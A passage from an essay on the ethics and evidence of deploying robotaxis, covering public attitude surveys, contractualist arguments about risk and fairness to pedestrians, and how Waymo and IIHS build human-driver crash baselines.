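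Shariff and colleagues found similar demands in the United States. In a survey of 1,745 adults, they asked half the participants how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. They asked the other half the same question about a human ride-share driver. Only 11 percent of those asked about a self-driving car would ride in one that was 10 percent safer, the level at which RAND's early policy would put cars on sale. The median participant believed that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In a second survey, of 896 people, the median participant claimed to be safer than 76 percent of US drivers. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted self-driving cars to be safer.

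Shariff and colleagues then tried to correct the overconfidence. They told half of the 1,925 people in an experiment that most people overrate themselves. These participants lowered their own ranking by about 12 percentile points and became less demanding of human drivers, but they did not significantly lower the standard they set for machines.

Many Americans still prefer a human driver. In a YouGov (2025) poll of 1,002 adults, 78 percent said they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one if cost and convenience were the same, and 9 percent would choose the driverless one. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) report in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that comfort with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars fell over those years, although the AAA polls show a decline in fear.

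Few of the people answering have tried the technology. The share was 5 percent in a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (*5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, 2026) and about one in fourteen among the 8,567 adults Batur and Pendyala (2026) surveyed in February and March. In the Pew survey, 40 percent of those who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5 percent of those who had not. Some of that gap must exist because people who are comfortable with the cars are more likely to try them. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat the answers of people who have never ridden in one as fixed.

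### Whom people blame

People may react differently to a crash if a human was also supposed to be driving. Awad et al. (2020) asked participants in five studies to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In most cases, a human and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other ready to intervene.

When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants mostly blamed the one that made it. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human. In one study, blame for the machine averaged 75.6 out of 100 when it drove alone, but 59.5 when a human supervisor also failed to act. The difference in blame between human and machine was about 17 points in the first two studies but under 3 points in the last, which used realistic news articles and a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The effect on a real jury could therefore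 be small.

Awad and colleagues worry that the public will underreact to faults in cars that share control with a person, and that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers. Driverless cars don't give manufacturers this protection, and an empty robotaxi has no one on board to blame, but when there are passengers, they still get some of the blame. *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属*, a study of how people assign responsibility for crashes of fully automated vehicles, found that participants in China and South Korea held passengers in driverless cars more responsible than passengers in ordinary taxis. The participants expected people who chose a driverless car to foresee what might happen.

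### A forecast or a moral standard

These surveys are weak forecasts of backlash. Most of them measure whether people would ride in the cars themselves, and someone who would never take a robotaxi may not mind if the neighbors do. A regulator who still reads them as a forecast can easily include it in the net safety test, because a program that the public shuts down saves fewer lives. In the worked example, public anger matters only because it could cut the total from 1,480 lives to 20.

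The regulator could also read the surveys as evidence of a moral standard, such as that machines may not kill people at a rate we tolerate from human drivers, or that someone must answer for every death. If such a standard is correct, it applies even when nobody protests. Suppose a company could hide its crashes and so prevent public anger. This would strengthen the case for launching early if the anger matters only as a bad effect of the launch, but it would be a further wrong if people are owed an explanation. A supporter of the net safety test can reply that hidden faults go unrepaired and that the truth may come out, but then the objection to hiding crashes depends on the consequences in each case.

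Most of the surveys cannot show that people want accountability for single failures. A demand for machines five times as safe is a stricter version of the net safety test, and a company could meet it without ever explaining a crash. FOX 4's *Poll* covers a survey that comes closer to measuring accountability, run in Austin, Dallas and Houston by a group campaigning for safer automated vehicles. Between 80 and 83 percent of respondents wanted companies to report all collisions to the government, and between 72 and 79 percent supported mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions. The exact percentages deserve some caution because a campaign group ran the survey.

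People can want robotaxis to be regulated without opposing them. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about robotaxis already in full operation, reports strong trust in the technology. About 78 percent of respondents supported government subsidies for robotaxis, and even more wanted regulation to ensure safe deployment.

### Are these attitudes a mistake?

If the public holds machines to a different standard, it could be wrong to do so. Shariff and colleagues attribute much of the resistance to bias. Half of the drivers in their second survey placed themselves in roughly the top quarter, and most of them must have been mistaken. Participants also wanted more safety from a machine than from a human driver offering the same ride.

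Shariff and colleagues connect this with "betrayal aversion," a particular dislike of harm from something meant to protect us. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people chose a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of not working over one with a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm. They accepted nearly twice the risk to avoid being harmed by the vaccine itself. People who reject a safer car because it might kill them in an unfamiliar way could be making the same mistake.

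Dissatisfaction with human drivers does not seem to increase support for AI drivers much. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, analyzed a 2024 survey of 5,410 US adults. People who worried more about dangerous driving in their community were slightly more favorable to AI drivers but less enthusiastic about AI in general, and the two tendencies almost canceled out.

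Some of the caution is reasonable, however. The average crash rate includes drunk and reckless drivers, so a careful, sober driver could become less safe by switching to a car that is only 10 percent safer than average. Overconfidence also does not explain very well why people demand more safety from machines, since Shariff and colleagues reduced the overconfidence without reducing that demand.

Distrust of the safety figures is a better explanation. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, lower trust statistically accounted for participants' lower acceptance of the machine's risk, while fear and dread did not. The researchers told participants that the machine was as safe as an average driver, but they may not have believed it. That doubt makes sense outside an experiment because, as Koopman points out, robotaxi companies hold crash data they do not release and use it to decide for themselves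 who was to blame.

Advocates have also oversold the cars. Shariff and colleagues criticize the common promise that automation will eliminate up to 94 percent of road deaths. The figure comes from the share of crashes that investigators attribute to human error, and the promise holds only if none of those crashes had another sufficient cause and machines add no new kinds of crash. A person who discounts a company's safety claims after hearing such promises is not simply prejudiced against machines. Zhang and colleagues found that comfort with driverless trains and subways rose while comfort with robotaxis fell, and that people's most common worry was malfunction.

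If people resist self-driving cars because they doubt the safety figures, independent crash investigations and public data should make them more willing to accept the cars, and accountability would then also reduce the risk of backlash. If they simply dislike being driven by a machine, better evidence should change little. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shariff and colleagues varied who vouched for the safety figure, so their experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

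## Whether lower average risk can be justified to each person

Suppose an independent check convinced everyone that machines would cut the imaginary city's yearly road deaths from 100 to 60. The families of the 15 people who died but would have survived without the machines could still object. They might accept that 55 other people are alive because of the machines and ask why that should make their own loss acceptable.

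Defenders of the net safety test usually add up everyone's gains and losses and choose the option with the best total. Utilitarians apply this method, called aggregation, to moral decisions in general. It appeals to people because it counts every life equally, so 55 lives outweigh 15. But the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out that under aggregation, a large enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another. A patient may accept a painful operation because the same patient later recovers, whereas in the city the 55 get the benefit and the 15 bear the loss.

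Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons, following John Rawls. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates it with C. S. Lewis's remark that if two people in a room have equally bad toothaches, nobody suffers twice the pain. Rüger also gives a case in which aggregation looks clearly wrong. We can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare some number of other people a mild headache. If the number is large enough, a utilitarian has to let Ann die. This case doesn't settle what the city should do, because in the city's choice the people on both sides stand to lose their lives.

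The best-known alternative is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. As Scanlon (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, an action is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only because of how it would affect their own lives, and they must consider other people's reasons. In his original 1998 version, this meant comparing the strongest individual objection on each side. Ann's objection to dying is stronger than anyone's objection to a headache, so we should save her rather than prevent any number of headaches.

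It is less clear what a contractualist should say about risk. Each resident of the city could object to a small chance of being killed by a machine or to the death itself, and contractualists disagree about which objection counts.

### A gamble in everyone's interest

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante answer, which judges a policy by what each person could expect beforehand. In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralyzed. A second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will die. Frick chooses the second vaccine.

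The argument starts with a single child. Rüger gives a healthy life a value of 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8, and death 0. The safe vaccine is then worth 8 to the child and the risky one 9.99, so anyone who cared only about that child would choose the risky one. The same is true of each of the other 999,999 children. If a child then dies, the doctors can tell the parents, without mentioning the other children, that they did what was best for that child given what anyone knew.

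The argument also applies to the city if the risk is spread evenly. With a million residents, each person's yearly risk of dying on the road falls from 100 in a million to 60 in a million. The machines give each resident a 55-in-a-million chance of being saved and a 15-in-a-million chance of being killed when they would otherwise have lived. Beforehand, this is a good trade for every resident, including the 15 who will be killed. It also answers the separateness objection, since the city is offsetting each person's risk against a benefit to the same person.

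Rahul Kumar has defended a similar view, and so has Aaron James in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). James worries that ex ante contractualism might turn out to be ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He answers that officials may add up costs and benefits only if the policy, judged in advance, benefits people in general and nobody can reasonably complain about the risk to themselves. An official who looked only at the total would ignore the second condition.

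The ex ante view has a weakness, which is that it depends on what people happen to know. Frick rejects a vaccine that is certain to fail for 1,000 children whom doctors have already identified, because those children would be better off with a paralyzed leg. In Rüger's version, the doctors know that exactly 1,000 children have the relevant gene but have lost the test results showing which ones. As far as anyone can tell, each child again has a 99.9 percent chance that the vaccine will work, so Frick has to allow it. Rüger thinks that losing the test results can't make this much moral difference.

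In Rüger's more extreme example, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of which is weak. You must let him either shoot at the weak box, killing the hostage inside, or slightly disfigure the other 25. If you can see who is in the weak box, a contractualist tells you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed when the villain shoots. With an unharmed life valued at 10 and a disfigured one at 9.5, shooting gives each hostage the higher expected value (9.62 against 9.52). Frick's view then allows one person's death to spare 25 others a fairly minor harm, which is the kind of trade contractualists had hoped to rule out.

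The same problem could arise with automated cars. A company that never tests whether its sensors detect wheelchair users can say that, as far as anyone knows, everyone gains from its cars, but it would lose that defence if it ran the test and found a fault. Frick partly answers this problem by excusing ignorance only when finding out would cost more than we can reasonably expect anyone to spend. Sorting crash records by type of road user is cheap, so a company that didn't do it would have no excuse.

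*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead proposes weighing each complaint by the objective risk rather than the risk people know about. The wheelchair user would then presumably have a strong complaint whether or not anyone had run the test. Rüger doubts that such objective probabilities exist.

### The complaint of whoever dies

On the ex post view, people's complaints depend on how they actually end up. Sophia Reibetanz, an early defender, argued that if we know a principle will lead to someone's death, that person has a full-strength complaint even if we don't know who it will be. In a more recent statement of the view, Zameska likewise counts the full value of an outcome, however improbable it was. The riskier vaccine is practically certain to fail to save at least one child, and dying is worse than losing the use of a leg, so the ex post view favors paralyzing one leg of each of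 the million children.

In the city, each of the 15 can object that deploying the machines would lead to their death. But if the city keeps its human drivers, 55 people will die whom the machines would have saved, and each of them has an equally strong complaint, so the objections of the 15 do not make a strong case against deployment.

Scanlon's original method had trouble with such ties because it compared only one person on each side. He calls this restriction a mistake in the 2025 paper. He imagines a rescuer in a boat who can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them, with three people on one and four on the other. Everyone has an equally strong reason to want rescue, and equal reasons counterbalance one another. Any one of the four can point out that the reasons of the other three on her rock counterbalance those of the three on the other rock, so nothing counterbalances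 her own. She can therefore reject a principle that lets the rescuer save the smaller group. If he saves the smaller group anyway, he wrongs each of the four individually.

If deploying the machines is like a rescue, the same reasoning supports deploying them. Any one of the 55 can point to 54 others, more than enough to counterbalance the 15. So the 55 could even have a complaint against a city that keeps its human drivers, under the same ex post view that seemed to protect the newly killed.

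Scanlon's argument applies only when the harms are equal. He has no general method for working out how many cases of paraplegia would counterbalance one death. A fleet that prevented 300 serious injuries a year but added five deaths would therefore be a harder case than the city.

The two views disagree more sharply when a fleet's benefit is convenience. Suppose a fleet saves each of the million residents an hour a week and kills one additional person a year. Many people would accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk for 52 extra hours, so the ex ante view would probably allow the fleet. An ex post contractualist would compare one person's death with another person's loss of an hour a week and forbid it. In a similar example from Scanlon, a technician is in great pain in a television transmitter room, and the station would have to interrupt a match to help. Scanlon argues that the viewers' enjoyment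 doesn't add up to a reason to leave the technician there, however many are watching.

But people also drive to matches, and some of them kill someone on the way. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012), Fried argues that many contractualist principles are aggregation under a different name, and that the others would forbid all action if we applied them to ordinary conduct that carries some risk. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), Scanlon departed from his earlier work and moved some way toward Frick, arguing that risk should sometimes count ex ante. That seems right for ordinary traffic, since a rule that forbids all driving can't help us choose between drivers.

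### When pedestrians' risk rises

The ex ante argument depends on the assumption that the machines lower everyone's risk. Lower total risk doesn't guarantee this, because the machines may shift risk from some people to others. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quote an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This would save 900 lives overall, but Goodall thinks people may not accept it.

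The table shows how this could happen in the city. The totals are the same as before, but a fifth of the residents travel mostly on foot.

| | Residents | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with machines | Yearly risk per million, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel mostly by car | 800,000 | 64 | 20 | 80, then 25 |
| Travel mostly on foot | 200,000 | 36 | 40 | 180, then 200 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 100 | 60 | 100, then 60 |

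The machines lower the average risk by 40 percent, but nobody can truthfully tell the pedestrians that this was in their interest. The machines also fail the German Ethics Commission's "equal measure" condition.

Some ex ante contractualists might still accept the machines. When a policy is good for some people and bad for others, Frick compares the strongest complaints on each side. Switching to machines would raise a pedestrian's yearly risk by 20 in a million and lower a car traveler's by 55 in a million, so on these figures the car traveler's complaint against keeping human drivers is stronger than the pedestrian's complaint against switching. The pedestrians could reply that they were already in more than twice as much danger. Scanlon is inclined to agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that people who would otherwise be worse off can have a stronger claim to the same benefit. On that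 view, the pedestrians' complaint might be stronger, but only if their worse starting point makes each unit of risk count nearly three times as much.

John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses the same conflict in public health, between saving as many people as possible and protecting those most at risk. John finds that ex ante contractualism fits common intuitions in many such cases but perhaps not all, and doubts that it can be a complete ethics of risk.

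A stricter rule would avoid the comparison. Morgan-Knapp, in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, argues that regulators should permit a socially beneficial but risky activity only if they can expect it to make nobody worse off. Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles that applies a similar rule to categories of road user. Either rule would keep the fleet in the table off the road and so lose 40 lives a year, which is a lot to give up to protect pedestrians from four additional deaths.

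The city may be able to avoid this trade-off. Suppose the machines could drive more slowly near pedestrians, which would cut deaths among people on foot from 40 to 34 and add a minute a day to car travelers' trips. The pedestrians' risk would fall to 170 in a million, lower than with human drivers, and everyone would gain. A pedestrian could object that the faster fleet adds 30 in a million to her yearly risk of dying, while a car traveler could object to the slower fleet only because of the lost minute. It is hard to see how the city could justify the faster fleet to the pedestrian, even though it passes the net safety test.

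Risk can also shift from future road users to present ones. In the earlier example of launching early, machines that were 10 percent more dangerous than people in the first decade caused 20 extra deaths but saved 1,440 lives over forty years. Koopman and Widen call such a decision ethically controversial. An 80-year-old would bear the extra risk and probably die before the benefits arrived. The launch was never in her interest, so the ex ante argument can't justify it to her.

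### The careful driver

The average can also hide that some people gain much less than others. Suppose that the yearly risk of death in a car depends only on who is driving and averages 10 in a million. Nine drivers in ten are sober and careful, with a risk of 7 in a million. The tenth drives drunk or recklessly, with a risk of 37 in a million. Machines with a risk of 6 in a million would be 40 percent safer than the average driver. But switching to them would cut a careful driver's risk by only 1 in a million and a dangerous driver's by 31 in a million, so the most dangerous tenth would account for more than three-quarters of the lives saved.

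If the machines had a risk of 8, they would still be 20 percent safer than average, but a careful driver who switched would be in more danger than before. She has little reason to object to other people buying the machines if she can keep driving her own car. She would probably benefit, because in real traffic dangerous drivers also kill other people, and some of those drivers would become passengers. She would have a much stronger objection if the state required her to switch. The ex ante argument can therefore support allowing the machines without supporting compulsion.

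### Hansson's fair system of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the claim that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Hansson developed this criterion after concluding that moral theories can't deal with risk just by weighing the probabilities of different outcomes.

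Under the net safety test, a pedestrian who objects to the fleet in the table has to explain why her extra risk should outweigh 40 lives. Hansson's criterion instead requires whoever exposes her to the risk to show that she benefits from a fair arrangement. The fast fleet fails this criterion if we consider only road safety. The slower fleet benefits her, but the arrangement could still be unfair, because her risk falls by 10 in a million and a car traveler's falls by 55.

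How widely we draw the system matters a great deal. A pedestrian who never rides in a car still depends on ambulances and deliveries, so a company could argue that she benefits from motor traffic as a whole. A system drawn that widely might justify almost any fleet. A sensible limit is to count only benefits that depend on exposing her to this particular risk. Ambulances would reach her just as well if the company fixed its cars, so they don't justify leaving a fault in place.

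### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

Scanlon's rescuer chooses whom to save but didn't put anyone on the rocks, whereas a company's cars run people over. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, and on that view the 15 have a stronger complaint than the argument about the rocks suggests.

This partly separates a company from a regulator. A company kills nobody in the city if it stays out, but will cause some of the 60 deaths if it enters. The regulator's position is closer to the rescuer's. It already licenses human drivers, who kill 100 people a year, and people will die whichever option it chooses. So it has good reason to compare total deaths.

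The distinction doesn't mean the company must keep its cars off the road. Human drivers also cause deaths, and nobody thinks they must all stop driving. But the distinction does affect how the company can answer for a particular crash. Koopman and Widen point out that under tort and criminal law, a person who saves 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide." A company whose car negligently kills a pedestrian can't excuse the crash by pointing to the people its other cars have saved.

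Koopman and Widen would also build a form of the distinction into the cars. Once the software expects to harm someone, it would not be allowed to endanger anyone who was not already threatened. This is consistent with the German Ethics Commission's rule against swerving into a pedestrian to save passengers. Koopman and Widen admit that their approach may not save the most lives, but consider it defensible until people agree on something better.

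### Known and unknown victims

People often do more to save a particular person than to prevent one death among strangers. Frick defends this preference in some cases. In one example, a miner named Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The mine could instead spend the money on safety, which would cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3 percent to 1 percent and save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones because he faces certain death, while forgoing the safety spending would leave each of the others with a risk only two percentage points higher.

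Rüger replies that this favors Jones because his claim is strongest, not because anyone knows his name. He adds that an ex post contractualist might rescue Jones too, since there is only about a 60 percent chance that the safety measures would save two or more miners. If 1,000 other miners worked there, the same measures would save 20 lives on average. Frick admits that at some number of expected deaths his theory "goes too far" and must be supplemented with other moral principles.

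The fact that the victim of a fatal robotaxi crash can be identified gives the city no reason to suspend the fleet, even though nobody can identify the people whom human drivers would kill during the suspension. A suspension can't save the person who has already died. It can only protect whoever the fleet would have killed next, and nobody knows who that is either. The case would be more like Jones's if a resident in a wheelchair had to cross the fleet's route every day and the company knew that its cars often failed to detect her.

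Before a crash, neither the company nor the regulator usually knows who will die, so in principle the distinction separates both of them from an ordinary driver but not from each other. James notes that the risk of killing someone on a trip to the store may be too small for one driver to consider, but matters to an authority that can see the pattern over thousands of trips. A company with a large fleet can see that pattern too, perhaps sooner than the regulator, because it holds the detailed crash data. It may therefore be the first to learn that a particular group is in danger.

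### Passengers and bystanders

Robotaxi passengers choose to ride, but pedestrians don't choose to have the cars drive past them. A utilitarian calculation treats their risks alike, but most people think it matters whether someone has accepted a risk. Scanlon argues that choice matters because it protects people, and that those who can refuse an arrangement have less reason to object to being bound by it. A passenger who distrusts the robotaxi company can take a bus, while a pedestrian can avoid its cars only by staying away from the streets where they operate.

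Even the passenger's choice justifies only some risks. She accepts the risk the company has told her about, and perhaps the ordinary risks of travel, but not the risk from a fault the company has concealed. She also cannot accept a risk on the pedestrian's behalf.

Pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, so the lack of consent is not an objection to machines in particular. If automated cars make walking safer, they reduce a risk that other people were already imposing. The objection is stronger when the cars make walking more dangerous, as in the table.

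Companies and regulators also have different tasks when it comes to consent. A company can ask its passengers to accept a risk and let them refuse, but it cannot ask everyone on the street. A regulator can represent those people, and the public can vote out the officials who appoint it. This gives the regulator authority to decide, but a majority vote is not the consent of each person who bears the risk. In the table, car travelers outnumber pedestrians four to one and could outvote them every time, so the regulator has a reason to check the risk to each group, whatever most residents want.

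### What a permission leaves open

These arguments show at most that the city may expose its residents to the machines, not what anyone owes the people the machines then harm. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism has particular trouble with this question because it fails to show that victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If a person had no valid complaint beforehand because the gamble was in her interest, it isn't obvious what complaint she has once she loses.

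A defender could make compensation part of the gamble. Most residents would presumably prefer a fleet whose operator pays the people it injures, even if fares were slightly higher. James similarly asks what efforts at compensation people could reasonably expect from then on. But on this view, compensation is a kind of insurance, owed only if the arrangement was worth its cost to people beforehand. The argument is also weaker when the fleet was never in the victim's interest, as with the pedestrians in the table.

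The ex post view gives a more direct explanation. Scanlon accepts that a reason is still a reason when others counterbalance it. The 55 may defeat the 15's objection to deployment, but each of the 15 still had as strong a reason to object as a person can have. Their families can accept that the city was right to allow the machines and still claim that they are owed something for their loss.

Either view can support a duty to repair. Any pedestrian could reasonably reject a principle that let a company leave a known and easily fixed fault in its cars, because it would expose pedestrians to extra danger to save the company a little money. Since the company can't fix a fault it hasn't found, it would also have to investigate its crashes. A duty to repair does not settle whether the company must explain itself to the families, or whether anyone is to blame.

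## Choosing the human drivers to compare with

In the imaginary city, everyone knew that human drivers killed 100 people a year. For a real fleet, analysts have to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles. This estimate is called the human baseline, and analysts who calculate it differently can disagree about whether the same cars are safer than human drivers.

### Building a baseline

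Analysts first choose which outcome to count. Robotaxis have not driven far enough for a useful comparison of deaths, so analysts count injuries, airbag deployments or crashes above some level of damage. The outcome has to be defined the same way for machines and people. Until an amendment took effect in June 2025, the federal crash reporting order covered even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. IIHS explains that human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than a certain amount of damage, often $1,000.

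The crash rates being compared must also use the same unit. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A company's record counts each of its vehicles that crashed, so the human baseline must also count vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure would make human drivers look 42 percent safer than they were.

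Next, analysts match the type of driving. If a fleet doesn't use freeways, they exclude freeway crashes and miles from the baseline, and they may also exclude trucks and motorcycles. They also match location within a city. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a robotaxi fleet in San Francisco that began in areas where human drivers crashed less than the county average. Once the service opened commercially, it moved toward denser areas, and the matching human crash rate was more than 30 percent above the county average. Comparing the fleet with the whole county would have overstated its relative safety at first and understated it later. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but time of day is harder to match because public data on human mileage usually come as annual averages.

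Analysts then correct for unreported crashes. The usual US estimate is that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to police, so analysts divide the recorded rate by 0.68. If police record 2 injury crashes per million miles, the corrected rate is about 2.9. A fleet's rate of 2.2 would be 10 percent above the recorded human rate but 25 percent below the corrected one. The correction is a national average, and underreporting may differ from city to city.

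Only then can analysts divide the fleet's crash rate by the human one.

### The IIHS study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) avoided the correction in *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study that found 68 percent fewer crashes, by judging which of the robotaxi crashes a person would have reported. They started with 1,692 reports that companies filed under the federal order between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicate reports of the same crash left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or with a person driving, and events that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm hitting a car. They also dropped two reports with too little detail, which left 736 crashes.

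The researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car operating without a driver.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. For the baseline, the researchers took the number of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas over roughly the same period and divided it by 222 billion miles of human driving. They left freeways out of both figures because Waymo's driverless cars did not drive on them at the time. The human rate was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent.

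| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

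The Austin result means very little, because one fewer crash would have changed Waymo's rate there from 4 percent higher than the human rate to 48 percent lower. Even the San Francisco result is imprecise, since it is based on only 25 crashes and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 58 percent.

The mix of cities has almost no effect on the comparison in the bottom row, even though San Francisco accounts for a third of Waymo's miles and only an eighth of the human miles. If human drivers had driven as far as Waymo did in each city, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, or 67 percent fewer, which is close to the difference in the bottom row.

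Whether Waymo's cars look safer than human drivers depends on which crashes the researchers judged a person would report, and they made that judgment from descriptions that companies wrote and often partly redacted. Their sample of 736 crashes included 372 of driverless Waymo cars. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83 percent higher than the human rate. If they had counted only the 25 they were confident a person would report, it would have been 88 percent lower than the human rate. The pattern of police involvement supports their judgment. The reports mentioned police in 68 percent of the crashes the researchers coded "yes" for whether a person would report them, 42 percent of those coded "maybe" and 16 percent of the rest.

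The result for injuries depends less on that judgment. Waymo's cars had 14 injury crashes, or 0.28 per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81 percent. In another seven crashes, nobody had recorded how serious any injuries were. If all seven count as injury crashes for Waymo and none of the similar human crashes do, the reduction is still 72 percent. Some of the reduction is unrelated to better driving, because nearly half of the 64 cars were empty and there were fewer people to hurt.

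Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. They had 85 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes. The study has almost no evidence about people outside the car, whose risk was central to the argument about fairness, because it includes only one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The cyclist crash rate was 19 percent higher than for human drivers, but with so few crashes the true rate could be anywhere from 62 percent lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high.

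### Waymo's own figures and the insurance study

Waymo publishes a larger comparison, and its latest release as of late November 2026 covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June, in the same four areas and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or a death. Its cars had about three of these serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison.

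These figures are much more informative about people outside the car. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 93 percent. It counts 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected, a reduction of 86 percent. If the baseline is right, Waymo's cars have not made their passengers safer by putting pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk. The IIHS result for cyclists, based on three crashes, does not contradict this.

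The smallest reduction in injury crashes, 48 percent, is in rear-end crashes. This fits the IIHS finding that human drivers still run into Waymo's cars fairly often. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these figures would include crashes that happened because a robotaxi kept braking too hard.

Waymo addresses the problem of empty cars by pointing to airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle also fell by 82 percent, which is a good reason to think empty seats explain only a small part of the reduction in injuries.

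Kusano and other Waymo researchers published an earlier version of the analysis in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96 percent below the human benchmark, with a confidence interval from 87 to 99 percent. Peer review gives some assurance about the method, but the paper and the IIHS study are not independent evidence, because Teoh and colleagues took their mileage from the paper and the two studies cover mostly the same driving.

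The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare its cars with human drivers using liability claims, which other people make against a car's insurer. According to Waymo's summary of the results, a study of 3.8 million miles found 76 percent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no injury claims. A later study of about 25 million miles found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims.

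Insurance claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police, so they are a useful check on the other studies. They also come closer to measuring responsibility, because people usually claim against a driver they think caused the crash. But they would mostly not reveal the problem if a robotaxi braked so hard that other drivers kept hitting it.

Of these studies, only the IIHS study was independent of Waymo, and it still relied on mileage that Waymo supplied. Waymo publishes the data behind its own comparison, including crash identifiers and mileage for small areas of each city, so outsiders can repeat the calculation with a different baseline.

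### Two baselines for San Francisco

In the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is smaller in San Francisco than in the other two larger cities. In Waymo's own figures, the advantage is largest there, with a rate of injury crashes 90 percent lower than that of human drivers. The results differ mainly because the IIHS study uses a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71, more than five times as high.

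Underreporting explains only part of the gap. Waymo corrects for it and IIHS does not, but the same correction would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.87. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to location. The IIHS baseline covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, but Waymo's cars drove roughly within San Francisco. Waymo uses crash rates from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most.

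Waymo's rate in the city is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. This is 90 percent below Waymo's own baseline for human drivers, 64 percent below the IIHS baseline with the correction for underreporting, and 47 percent below the IIHS baseline without it. The last two comparisons are somewhat unfair to Waymo, which counts any alleged injury, whereas the IIHS researchers left out some minor complaints of pain. Depending on the baseline, Waymo's cars have between about a tenth and just over half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers.

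Waymo's approach is better in principle, because dense streets are more dangerous and its cars spend a lot of time on them. The IIHS baseline is therefore probably too low, and its 35 percent figure probably understates the benefit in San Francisco. But Waymo's baseline involves more modeling, and Waymo, which benefits from a high figure, did that modeling itself. A regulator deciding on San Francisco alone would have good reason to ask someone else to redo the modeling.

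### Which human driver

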